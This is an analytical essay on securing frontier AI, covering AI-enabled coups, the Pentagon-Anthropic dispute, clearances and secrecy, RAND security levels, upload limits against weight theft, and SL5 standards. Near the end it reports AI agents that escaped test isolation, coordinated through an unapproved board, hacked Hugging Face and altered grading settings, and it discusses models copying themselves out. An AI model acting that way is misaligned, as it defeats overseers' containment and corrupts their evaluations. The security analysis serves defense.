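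Aschenbrenner describes this danger in the *Situational Awareness* chapter on the race with China, where a dictator has millions of robot police, AI systems that check every citizen for dissent, and an army programmed for perfect obedience. Such a ruler would have no reason to fear coups or popular uprisings. Every past dictatorship has ended, but this one might not. The same tools would work for a ruler of any country, and Aschenbrenner himself extends the argument to American CEOs in a footnote about coups. He doesn't apply it to an American president, though he writes that anyone would find it hard to resist using this power, and he hopes the country can rely on the wisdom of the Framers of the Constitution. But the Framers divided power among branches of government that all needed people to carry out their decisions, so their design is least reliable when machines can do so instead.

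*Situational Awareness* proposes some safeguards, including oversight by Congress and checks from a coalition of allied democracies. *America's Superintelligence Project*, by Jeremie and Edouard Harris, proposes modeling the controls on the nuclear chain of command. That is a sensible place to start, but the nuclear system mainly confirms that an order came from the president and does not judge whether the order is sane. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order was sane. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him.

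A better answer is to build AI systems that refuse illegal orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers and governments to require that AI systems obey the law and never help with a coup, to audit models for hidden loyalties, and to give several independent parties access to the strongest capabilities. It would then be an advantage that copies of a model make the same decisions, because if one copy of a well-trained model rejects an illegal order, they all will, whereas a frightened conscript may give in. The model's rules would then provide some of the limits on power that a constitution provides now, so it would matter a great deal who writes them.

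### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Early in 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over such rules. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It had relaxed its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these terms, and most of the chronology, from the appeals court's opinion. The prohibited uses are much like the robot army and surveillance system of the dictator Aschenbrenner describes.

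In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave him until February 27 to accept the term. Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk if it refused, and to invoke the Defense Production Act to make it remove its restrictions on use. Amodei refused on February 26. He pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

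Amodei did not object to all military uses, but he argued that current models were too unreliable to select and kill targets with no person involved. He also said surveillance law had fallen behind, because agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A Pentagon spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department wanted neither fully autonomous weapons nor mass surveillance of Americans, and that such surveillance was illegal. His reply only partly addressed Amodei's concerns, since much of what Amodei feared is legal.

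The administration's response went well beyond ending a contract. Trump ordered every federal agency to permanently stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth banned defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even non-military business, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, a designation for products that might expose the government to spying or sabotage. Three days later, his department ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days. Hegseth never used the Defense Production Act.

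The official reasons came largely from a memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He cited Anthropic's refusal to allow all lawful uses and its ability to change Claude's guardrails and weights. He also cited an episode involving the January 3 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and Michael wrote that this made him doubt whether the company would keep its software running. Anthropic suggested he had misunderstood.

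Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

| | Section 3252, a procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| First ruling | March 26: blocked the government's measures for the time being | April 8: refused to suspend the designation |
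| Main ruling | August 27: set the designation aside | September 25: upheld the designation, 2 to 1 |
| Position in November 2026 | Anthropic has won in the trial court | Designation in force; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

According to Lawfare, the government said in San Francisco that it distrusted Anthropic and feared that undisclosed guardrails reflecting the company's private morality could endanger troops and civilians. In March, Judge Rita Lin wrote that the ban looked "designed to punish" Anthropic for seeking assurances about spying and autonomous weapons (Tillman, 2026, *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump’s Ban on Anthropic AI*). In August, she called the evidence behind the government's actions slim and found that the government had retaliated unlawfully (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

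Two of the three judges in Washington sided with the Pentagon under the other law. Judge Gregory Katsas read it as covering anyone who might manipulate a product so that it stops performing its function, whatever the motive. Anthropic said it had no back door or kill switch. Katsas answered that the company reshapes Claude's behavior every time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using an old version forever. He also rejected Anthropic's free speech claim because he thought Hegseth had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions about AI policy.

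Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The law lists "manipulate" beside words such as "sabotage", so she concluded that Congress meant deceptive and hostile acts, not a contractor openly enforcing its own restrictions. She warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will also have to choose between accepting the secretary's demands and risking designation as a national security threat.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, since it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Winning might not bring the work back,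 since by September the Pentagon expected to have all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models within weeks (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

### What the two sides conclude from it

The Pentagon's view is that Anthropic, a private company, tried to decide which lawful operations the military could carry out. Aschenbrenner makes a similar complaint about chief executives. Katsas's point about retraining strengthens the argument, because whoever trains a model can change what it will do, and an army cannot safely depend on a supplier that may change its mind during a war. Anthropic's supporters believe the government used a law against saboteurs to punish the company for stating its limits openly. They can also argue that those limits concerned the two uses most dangerous to a democracy.

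Both sides have a point, but refusing to sell a product for two purposes is very different from commanding an army. The Pentagon could turn to other suppliers, and it did. If the labs merged into The Project, the Pentagon would have no alternative supplier. A refusal by the merged lab would then be a real private veto over defense policy. If the government had the power to overrule the lab, it would face no outside refusal. A merger would therefore make the problem worse whichever side is right.

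The case also tests the institutions Aschenbrenner trusts. Lin blocked the government's measures within a month, which is fast for a court, but her final decision took until the end of August, six months after the dispute came to a head. In an intelligence explosion of 5 OOMs a year, effective compute would grow about 300-fold in those six months. When the Washington judges refused to suspend the designation in April, they gave weight to the active military conflict and described the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to arrive during the tensest international situation ever seen, when judges would probably be most deferential.

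Many outsiders supported Anthropic in court. Clearinghouse lists briefs from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) with the Center for Democracy & Technology, from retired senior military officers, from 149 former judges, and from employees of OpenAI and Google acting in their personal capacities. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, joined the libertarian Cato Institute and others in the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression et al.'s *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, has long campaigned to close the gap Amodei described, which lets agencies buy personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant to collect. These groups were concerned with surveillance and government retaliation, and their arguments apply only indirectly to Aschenbrenner's plan.

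### Lawful in secret

How well the phrase "any lawful use" protects people depends on how officials interpret the law. From 2006 the National Security Agency collected records of most Americans' phone calls with the approval of a court that sat in secret. The public learned of this in 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents about it. The ACLU sued, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the statute had never authorized the program, which the government had treated as lawful for nine years.

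Secrecy also made surveillance hard to challenge in court. A few months before Snowden's leak, the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a different program because the plaintiffs, whom the ACLU represented, could not prove that the government was watching them. Citizens who suspected The Project of misusing its models would face the same obstacle. Even the terms on which the military already uses AI are hard to find out. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes records of the Pentagon's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that The Intercept had to sue to obtain.

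A congressional committee with cleared members and technical staff could examine secret work that the public cannot see, which would be an advantage over the Manhattan Project. But members of the intelligence committees cannot tell voters what they learn in closed sessions. During the NSA's phone records program, some of them could do little more than hint that something was wrong.

### What researchers would give up

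In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expects "invasive restrictions" on the core researchers, including extreme vetting, constant monitoring and "reduced freedom to leave". They would work in a SCIF, a guarded room or building shielded against eavesdropping. He thinks life there would not be so bad, since AI researchers in San Francisco already spend most of their time with each other.

An applicant for a high-level security clearance must give investigators up to ten years of addresses and jobs, along with foreign contacts, debts and drug use, and some agencies also require a polygraph. The government normally clears only US citizens. At labs where a large share of the researchers are Chinese nationals, this would exclude many people because of their citizenship rather than their conduct. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order on Anthropic's models was an early example of such a restriction,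 since it covered the company's own foreign staff.

People who get in remain bound by their obligations after they leave the job. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon, breaking his promise to submit it to the agency for review first. When the government sued, it conceded for the purposes of the case that the book contained no classified information. In 1980 the Supreme Court nevertheless made him hand over all his profits.

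Aschenbrenner doesn't explain what "reduced freedom to leave" means. The Thirteenth Amendment prohibits involuntary servitude, so the government could hardly forbid a civilian to resign, but it could restrict foreign travel or work for a competitor. At Los Alamos, where the Manhattan Project designed the atomic bomb, the army censored mail and limited travel. The physicist Joseph Rotblat asked to leave in late 1944, when he learned that Germany had given up its bomb program. Security officers confronted him with a file accusing him of spying for the Soviet Union. He refuted the main charges and was allowed to leave on the condition that he not tell his colleagues why.

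Because he stayed silent, the other scientists did not hear a reason to reconsider their own work. AI researchers who resign today can usually say why, and the public has learned much of what it knows about conditions in the labs from those who did. Aschenbrenner was able to give his side of his dismissal on a podcast. If the government had classified the document he shared with outside researchers, he could have gone to prison for sharing it.

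He would presumably accept this as necessary to keep superintelligence from foreign spies, and it may be necessary for the few hundred people in the core team. The Project would still need a way for them to raise an alarm outside their chain of command, such as a protected channel to cleared members of Congress. The anonymous dissent that Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse proposes for a centralized project would help, but constant monitoring would make it difficult to keep anyone anonymous.

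### Born secret

The government can normally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. The main exception is nuclear weapon designs, which the Atomic Energy Act treats as classified even if a private citizen works them out from public sources. Lawyers call such information *born secret*.

The courts have hardly tested this rule. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, which he had worked out from unclassified material and interviews. A federal judge stopped publication, although American courts almost never allow the government to censor an article in advance. ACLU lawyers represented the magazine's editors. The government dropped the case that September, after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether born secrecy is constitutional.

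Aschenbrenner wants to keep the key algorithmic secrets from China, but he does not ask for a "born secret" law, which would classify them no matter who discovered them. Contracts and clearances bind only the people who accept them, so a professor or startup outside The Project that discovered the same method could publish it. Preventing that would take something like the Atomic Energy Act, and such a law would restrict speech far more than the original. The methods that make AI models more efficient are ordinary computer science that thousands of students and companies use for harmless purposes, whereas few people outside the government have any use for a warhead design.

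Such a law would also face a free-speech objection, which applies more directly to software than to bomb designs because software is a form of writing. In the 1990s the EFF supported Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who wanted to publish an encryption program without an export license. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the license requirement was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final ruling. The National Security Agency's reported interest in requiring clearances for sensitive cryptography research could reopen the question for work done with AI.

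### The Oppenheimer hearing

J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the Los Alamos laboratory and, after the war, advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge of nuclear weapons. In 1949 he and his fellow advisers recommended against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. The commission suspended his clearance in December 1953. The charges against him included his old Communist associations, which the army had known about when it hired him, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

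Oppenheimer's 1954 security hearing was secret and unfair. The FBI had tapped his conversations with his lawyers, who had no clearance and had to leave the room when classified evidence came up. The hearing board found him loyal but voted 2 to 1 against restoring his clearance. The Atomic Energy Commission upheld that result 4 to 1, one day before the clearance would have expired anyway. In December 2022, 55 years after his death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm voided the decision because the process had been flawed.

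A researcher who lost his clearance today would have more procedural rights than Oppenheimer did, but still little chance of overturning the decision in court. The Supreme Court held in 1988, in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, that nobody has a right to a clearance and that judges should generally leave such decisions to the executive. An adviser on The Project who urged a pause would know that the officials he was contradicting could end his access. The consequences could also be worse than in 1954, when Oppenheimer kept his post as director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and could still work on physics. If The Project held the only frontier models and most of the chips, an AI researcher who lost his clearance would also lose the means to do frontier research.

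## What it takes to stop a state from stealing an AI model

Aschenbrenner asks researchers to accept vetting, monitoring and a guarded workplace because he thinks nothing less will keep foreign spies away from their models. But spies can also reach the models without going through staff, and most of his proposals concern buildings, networks and chips.

### The threat in the series

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner wanted labs to protect their algorithmic secrets immediately, but he thought stolen model weights would matter little until models could do AI research. A copy of GPT-4 would not have helped China much unless China also knew how to build something better. His worst fear was that China would steal an automated AI researcher just before the intelligence explosion. China could then put copies of it to work and start its own intelligence explosion, even if Chinese labs had been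 far behind. How much China gained would depend on how many chips it had.

He expects attackers to spend billions of dollars, employ thousands of people and perhaps send special forces. Against them he proposes:

- data centers with no connection to outside networks (*air-gapped* ones), guarded like the most secure military bases
- the same protection for clusters that only run models
- researchers with security clearances, working in the guarded rooms called SCIFs
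- approval from several people before any code runs
- encryption built into the hardware, so that someone who controls the computer still can't read the weights
- close inspection of the whole hardware supply chain, and strict limits on outside software
- constant attempts by the NSA to break in

Aschenbrenner worries that labs will neglect the second of these measures. Clusters that run models will probably be larger than those that train them, and during an intelligence explosion labs will badly want to use them for automated researchers. Every such cluster would hold a complete copy of the weights. This measure is also the hardest to combine with a commercial business, because customers reach a model over the internet and an air-gapped cluster isn't connected to it.

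### RAND's five levels

For details, Aschenbrenner refers readers to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the research organization RAND. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at the leading labs. The researchers sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and defined a security level (SL) for each.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Independent layers of defense |
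|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | None specified |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort | None specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist organizations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence services | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 |

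RAND is more cautious about its top level, SL5. It says a system at any of the first four levels can "likely" stop its attackers, but that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them.

The study lists 38 methods of attack in nine categories. Four categories are familiar from ordinary hacking: running unauthorized code, stealing passwords and other credentials, breaking access controls, and bypassing them, for example by finding a less protected copy. The other five are physical entry, compromised suppliers, attacks specific to AI, eavesdropping and other ways into isolated networks, and employees whom spies have bribed, blackmailed or planted. Attackers have already used the vast majority of the 38 methods against real targets. Strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another, so a lab with flawless software can still lose its weights to a bribed engineer.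 Eight of the methods are probably out of reach for criminals but not for states, and a company that has only defended itself against criminals may never have considered them.

The levels are cumulative, and the last two change how a lab works far more than the first three.

| Area | SL3 | What SL4 and SL5 add |
|---|---|---|
| Storing the weights | Centrally managed, dedicated machines | A completely isolated network, with a hardware limit on how fast data can leave |
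| Using the weights | Software that makes copying difficult | Special hardware for every outside connection, and encryption that protects weights in use |
| Eavesdropping | Regular sweeps for hidden devices | Protection against signals that leak through timing or radio emissions |
| Staff | A program to detect insider threats | Occasional integrity tests, supervised access for everyone, and bodyguards for some people |
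| Suppliers | Security as good as the lab's own | Hardware and software made by the lab itself or by extremely reliable sources |
| Testing | An elite outside team that knows the system's design | Testers with experience of intelligence agencies, and a search for flaws nobody has reported |

Defenses are layered because any single layer may fail. An attacker with a 50% chance of getting through each layer will get through two layers 25% of the time and eight layers only 0.4% of the time. With a 90% chance at each layer, the attacker would still get through all eight 43% of the time. These figures assume that the layers fail independently, which isn't true if one corrupt administrator can switch them all off.

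RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. One obstacle was that nobody knew how to protect a model at that level while customers were using it. RAND recommended developing a sealed device, like the chips that guard encryption keys, that could run a model without revealing its weights.

### What a limit on outgoing data can do

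Weights have one unusual property that helps the defender, which is that the file is enormous. A stolen password or a page of source code can leave a network in an instant, but a model takes time:

time to copy = size of the file ÷ speed of the connection

For a file of 2 terabytes (2 million megabytes), this gives:

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 100 megabytes a second | 5.6 hours |
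| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days |
| 1 gigabyte a day | 2,000 days, or about five and a half years |

A thief could copy the whole model in under six hours at the first speed, while the second would give the lab three weeks to notice. The last row comes from Karvonen (2024), *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, who put the size of GPT-4 at 2 terabytes.

Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* set out the idea. If the lab enforces the limit outside the computers that run the model, the limit holds even when an attacker has taken over all of them. The defender then only has to make sure that nothing gets around one simple device, rather than find every flaw in millions of lines of software. Anthropic has adopted such limits, according to Rinberg's summary of a paper he wrote with Karvonen and others.

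The main difficulty with limiting outgoing data is that a lab also has to answer its customers. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a post from 2026, estimates that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day, or an average of 12 megabytes a second. If all of it came from one site, a limit of 1 megabyte a second would cut off most customers, while a limit of 12 would let a thief copy out a 2-terabyte model in two days. But as a commenter on the post pointed out, someone would notice if every request to OpenAI failed for a whole day, so a careful thief could use only the spare capacity. If the limit were 20% above normal traffic, the thief would need ten days to copy out the same model.

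The lab can improve on this by compressing its answers, as the post proposes, and lowering the limit to match. Karvonen suggests checking whether a language model can predict the outgoing data, as it could with ordinary text but not with a stream of weights. But a thief can compress the weights too. If someone could shrink them a hundredfold, the 23 days in the table would fall to 5.6 hours. A thief who has broken into ten sites with copies can also take a different tenth of the file from each, so the lab has to set its limit for all the copies together.

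A limit on network traffic doesn't stop someone from carrying the model out on a disk, so it has to be combined with searches and guards. It also can't stop a rival from training an imitation on the model's answers, and it hardly slows the theft of an algorithmic secret, which may be a few lines of code. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed heatedly about limits on output. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm legitimate use. Both could be right about different clusters. A cluster that runs only automated researchers can work with a very low limit, because most of what the models write can stay inside, but a cluster with millions of customers can't. The models Aschenbrenner most wants to protect would be in the first kind of cluster.

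### Where the labs stand

Nobody can judge a lab's security from outside, so the public estimates come from people who have worked in or with the labs. Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on security at Anthropic until 2022, made an informed guess in a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, that most labs were between SL2 and SL3. In *Security*, Thiergart (May 2025) thought that most were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, while a few might be starting on SL4 and some were much lower.

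On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, reports that two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) gives the same range, but Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts both below SL3.

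These estimates are rough and come from different people, but they suggest that the labs have moved up at most one level in nearly three years. Anthropic did expand its security team, from two part-time members in 2022 to a few dozen people by early 2024, according to Ladish. But progress has been slow partly because the labs' systems have grown too, and because each RAND level requires much more expensive measures than the one before.

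Foreign spies may already have stolen model weights. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, the Harrises write that lab insiders told them state actors were regularly stealing leading models. The insiders are anonymous, and no government or lab has publicly confirmed such a theft. The known cases are leaks of models from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in early 2024, which RAND cites as proof that a developer can permanently lose control of a leading model.

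The labs have committed to less security than Aschenbrenner asks for. In 2024 he noted that Google DeepMind, which probably had the best security of any lab, placed itself at the bottom of its own five-level scale. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo later criticized DeepMind for planning to protect models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties with SL2 security. That level does not cover criminal syndicates or insiders. He wrote that OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Nevo led the RAND study and helped design the SL scale he uses to judge the labs.

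Anthropic used to promise to pause if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. It now argues that some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* lists a RAND security level among the measures affected. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) therefore includes separate recommendations for the whole industry. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, these recommendations name SL4 and call for protection against insiders, including the chief executive. Anthropic still holds its own models to an earlier standard of protection, which must now cover insider threats.

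Anthropic's change of policy supports Aschenbrenner's view that competition makes labs neglect security. Nevo gives two economic reasons for this neglect. A company bears only a small part of the harm from a theft, and a company that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that don't. A rule that applied to all companies would remove the second reason.

### The SL5 Task Force

The most serious attempt to make SL5 possible comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that Thiergart leads with Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology. It began in March 2025 and had about 40 members that May. A year later it had a 100-person technical group that included security engineers from the labs, government specialists and data center companies.

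The task force wants labs to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to put full SL5 protection in place within six months of deciding to. It doesn't ask them to adopt SL5 now. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) is a first draft of the requirements, starting with those that take longest to meet, such as the ones for buildings and chips. It assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts with skills years ahead of public knowledge, who spend several years and up to $1 billion on one operation.

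Their design places networks called *weight enclaves* inside a larger network. The larger network has no connection to the outside world, though it may link several buildings through encrypted lines. Each line needs two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that one hidden flaw does not expose the traffic. Each enclave is in a single building, and only the enclaves hold the most capable models. Nothing runs in an enclave until the lab has tested and signed it, and hardware limits how fast data can leave. When AI systems do research, their experiments run outside the enclaves in confined environments.

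The rooms follow the government's standards for secret work. They have no wireless devices, visitors pass through double doors one at a time, and two authorized people must always be present. Two people must also approve important operations on the weights. The draft uses five private levels of vetting and monitoring instead of government clearances.

Thiergart and colleagues are open about what they can't yet solve:

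- Current AI chips fall short. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, important protections depend on a separate processor, and the makers of commercial chips don't claim to resist physical attacks. New security features take years to design.
- Large amounts of data could move between enclaves only on encrypted disks. This might make it impossible to train one model across several sites.
- Training data can contain hidden instructions or other sabotage, and nobody has a reliable way to detect them when a skilled attacker has planted them.
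- Private vetting may not catch a spy whom a government has prepared for years.

The third problem, sabotage, would remain even if China caught up with the American labs and no longer needed to steal their models. Thiergart expects that two equally advanced countries would have strong reasons to sabotage each other's AI research, and a limit on outgoing data does not stop something harmful from coming in.

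NIST (2026), the federal agency for technical standards, included the draft in a July workshop along with a proposed RAND standard for SL3. In August it published its own draft of basic recommendations for AI data centers, described in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley. Existing standards leave gaps. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* points out that monitoring tools made for office networks may not keep up with the amount of data in an AI cluster. The drafts and workshops do not protect anything yet, but a law can't require a common standard until one exists.

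Estimates of time and money vary widely. Ladish said in 2024, citing an early version of RAND's study, that some of the necessary research might take five years, and he guessed that SL5 would cost an AI company about a third of its budget. Nevo expects full-scale facilities to cost tens of billions of dollars, which seems to include the data center itself. Aschenbrenner expected the largest cluster of 2026 to cost about the same. Nevo would start with small pilot sites that run models but don't train them, partly to give the government somewhere safe to put a model that turns out to be more dangerous than its makers expected.

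Aschenbrenner now expects AI to do nearly all of Anthropic's research by late 2027, but the task force hopes to have SL5 ready in 2028 or 2029. A lab would then need six months to switch over, half the length of the intelligence explosion he describes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* accepts that, without a change of course, SL5 will probably come after AI has automated its own research. If Aschenbrenner's forecast is right, the labs will have to choose between stopping to wait for better security and carrying on with models that a determined state could steal. If it is a few years too early, SL5 will be ready roughly when it is needed.

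### Can anyone reach SL5?

RAND's experts largely agreed about how to stop criminals but disagreed about how to stop states. Their views ranged from thinking that the measures for SL3 would be enough against any attacker to believing that no system could be a significant obstacle to a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some said that a lab could not protect its models unless it cut the number of people who could use the weights to a few dozen at most, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

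Ladish is more hopeful about security than about most problems in AI safety, because security needs no new fundamental science. Engineers already know how to build secure software, hardware and buildings, but would have to combine them at an unusual scale. Thiergart thinks the work started about three years late but could still succeed, and that even partial success would make attacks much more expensive. But Nevo writes that no existing facility or plan lets anyone both make full use of a leading model and defend it against a determined state.

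The argument is hard to settle because a lab can't easily tell whether its defenses have worked. The best operations go unnoticed for years, and many never become public, so a lab that has detected no theft may have missed one. Hired testers are of limited help, since they are less skilled than the best government hackers and can't legally plant spies among the staff or blackmail a supplier. The most convincing test is an attack by an agency as capable as the enemy's, so Nevo proposes exercises every three months, led by the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA. The exercises would use previously unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and deception.

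### Must the government run it?

Aschenbrenner argues that stopping a state from stealing a model takes a government. A security expert told him that even after an all-out private effort on security, China could probably still get the weights if that were its top priority, and that reducing the chance below 10% would more or less require a government project. The expert is anonymous and the 10% figure is a guess, but RAND and the task force also doubt that companies can do it alone. Only a government can vet applicants as thoroughly as a spy agency does, imprison people for leaks, or post soldiers at the gate.

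None of this requires the government to own the labs, and the experts disagree about how involved it should be. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (2026), Feldman, Xiao and Dagher argue that lab security is a national responsibility and should not be left to private business decisions. Nevo wants government-owned data centers that private partners help to operate, much like the Energy Department's national laboratories. Ladish thinks handing the whole problem to the government would be "a recipe for disaster" and wants a partnership instead. In his view, the government has the best attackers, but most of the best defenders work at technology companies, which also understand AI better and can pay more.

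Thiergart doubts that the government's usual methods would suit the labs. Like the Harrises, she considers clearances too slow for labs with so many foreign staff. She also thinks dividing researchers into sealed compartments would slow their work too much, and she is less optimistic than the Harrises that engineers would move to a remote site. She would adapt what the government knows instead of copying its procedures, which is why the SL5 draft allows offices in San Francisco to connect to distant data centers.

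Regulation is another possibility. RAND has studied how the nuclear, chemical and health care industries enforce security rules. It found that capable leadership, clear requirements, compliance checks and penalties make such systems work. Private companies own most American nuclear power plants and pay for their armed guards, while a federal agency writes the rules and inspects for compliance. Nevo also cites the nuclear regulator as a precedent for stricter vetting.

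The government's own record of protecting secrets is poor. Chinese hackers stole about 22 million records from the Office of Personnel Management, including personal details from security clearance applications. They also took designs for the F-35 fighter. By Ladish's account, the United States had spent more than $50 billion on the F-35's intellectual property alone. The NSA and the CIA have both lost hacking tools. Aschenbrenner admits that the record is imperfect and lists the stolen personnel files among his examples of what foreign spies can do.

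Some of these failures are more relevant than others. The personnel office was an ordinary civilian agency with old computers, and it did not hold the government's most secret weapons. The theft of the F-35 designs is a closer parallel, because the hackers got in through contractors with weaker security, and an AI data center also depends on a long chain of suppliers. The Harrises write that China makes key data center components and could use many of them for spying or sabotage. A change of owner would not remove that equipment. The breaches at the NSA and the CIA are the most troubling for Aschenbrenner, since he is counting on that kind of expertise to protect the labs.

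The evidence supports a large government role in vetting, testing and physical protection, and probably a legal requirement that every lab meet the same standard. The case for government ownership is much weaker. The state's main advantages over companies are legal power and knowledge of how spies work, and it can use both to help a private lab.

### When the model is the insider

Aschenbrenner says little about security against the models themselves. He calls it the first line of defense against an AI system that its makers can't control, and wants labs to build and test a superintelligence in an air-gapped cluster. Thiergart and colleagues treat such a model as an unusual kind of insider that might sabotage research or copy itself to another computer. Many defenses against spies would also work against it, but their first draft contains none designed for it. Thiergart thinks strong containment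 would give people more time to find a better solution, but doesn't believe any system could contain a superintelligence forever.

This threat became real in July 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. According to an OpenAI account that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (2026), five agents also ran commands on the company's own research computers on July 19, changing settings for the evaluation and retrieving private code used for grading.

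None of this required a spy, and the agents did not have to want power or freedom to cause serious trouble. A limit on outgoing data would slow down a model that tried to copy its weights elsewhere, just as it would slow down a thief. It would not have stopped the five agents on OpenAI's computers, which did their damage without taking a model anywhere. The SL5 draft's confined environments are a more relevant defense, but only if the confinement works, and OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents too.

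The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published further evidence on December 1, 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The two OpenAI models took over the institute's most difficult simulated company network in every run they completed, without human help. The institute had hardened the network and had not deliberately left a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The conditions favored the attackers, since the models' safeguards were off, a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, and the network, unlike a real lab's, had no security team defending it.

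The result also matters for outside attackers. RAND based its levels on what human teams could do in 2024, and warned that some attacks might become much easier. If cheap AI lets a criminal group do what once took an intelligence service, a lab at SL3 will no longer be safe from criminals. The labs that Faisal describes as at or just below SL3 would then have less protection than their level was defined to provide, even though their defenses had not changed.

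Defenders can use the same models, and the labs get them first. For a few hundred dollars, a lab could have its newest model attack a replica of the lab's own network before anyone outside has access to the model. But fixing the flaws is harder than finding them. Nevo warns that defenders usually adopt new tools more slowly than attackers, because they must evaluate and approve each change before installing it on a system people depend on.

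## How much secrecy protects, and what it costs

A limit on outgoing data can keep a huge file inside a building, but it can't stop an engineer from leaving with an idea she remembers. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner still argues that the ideas need protecting first, because the labs are already inventing the methods that will produce AGI, and a method that leaks today will still be useful in every later training run.

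### What a secret is worth

Aschenbrenner values the secrets at a cluster 10 to 100 times larger. His trend for algorithmic efficiency is 0.5 of an order of magnitude (OOM) a year, so a country that keeps *T* years of advances to itself gains an advantage of

10^(0.5 × *T*)

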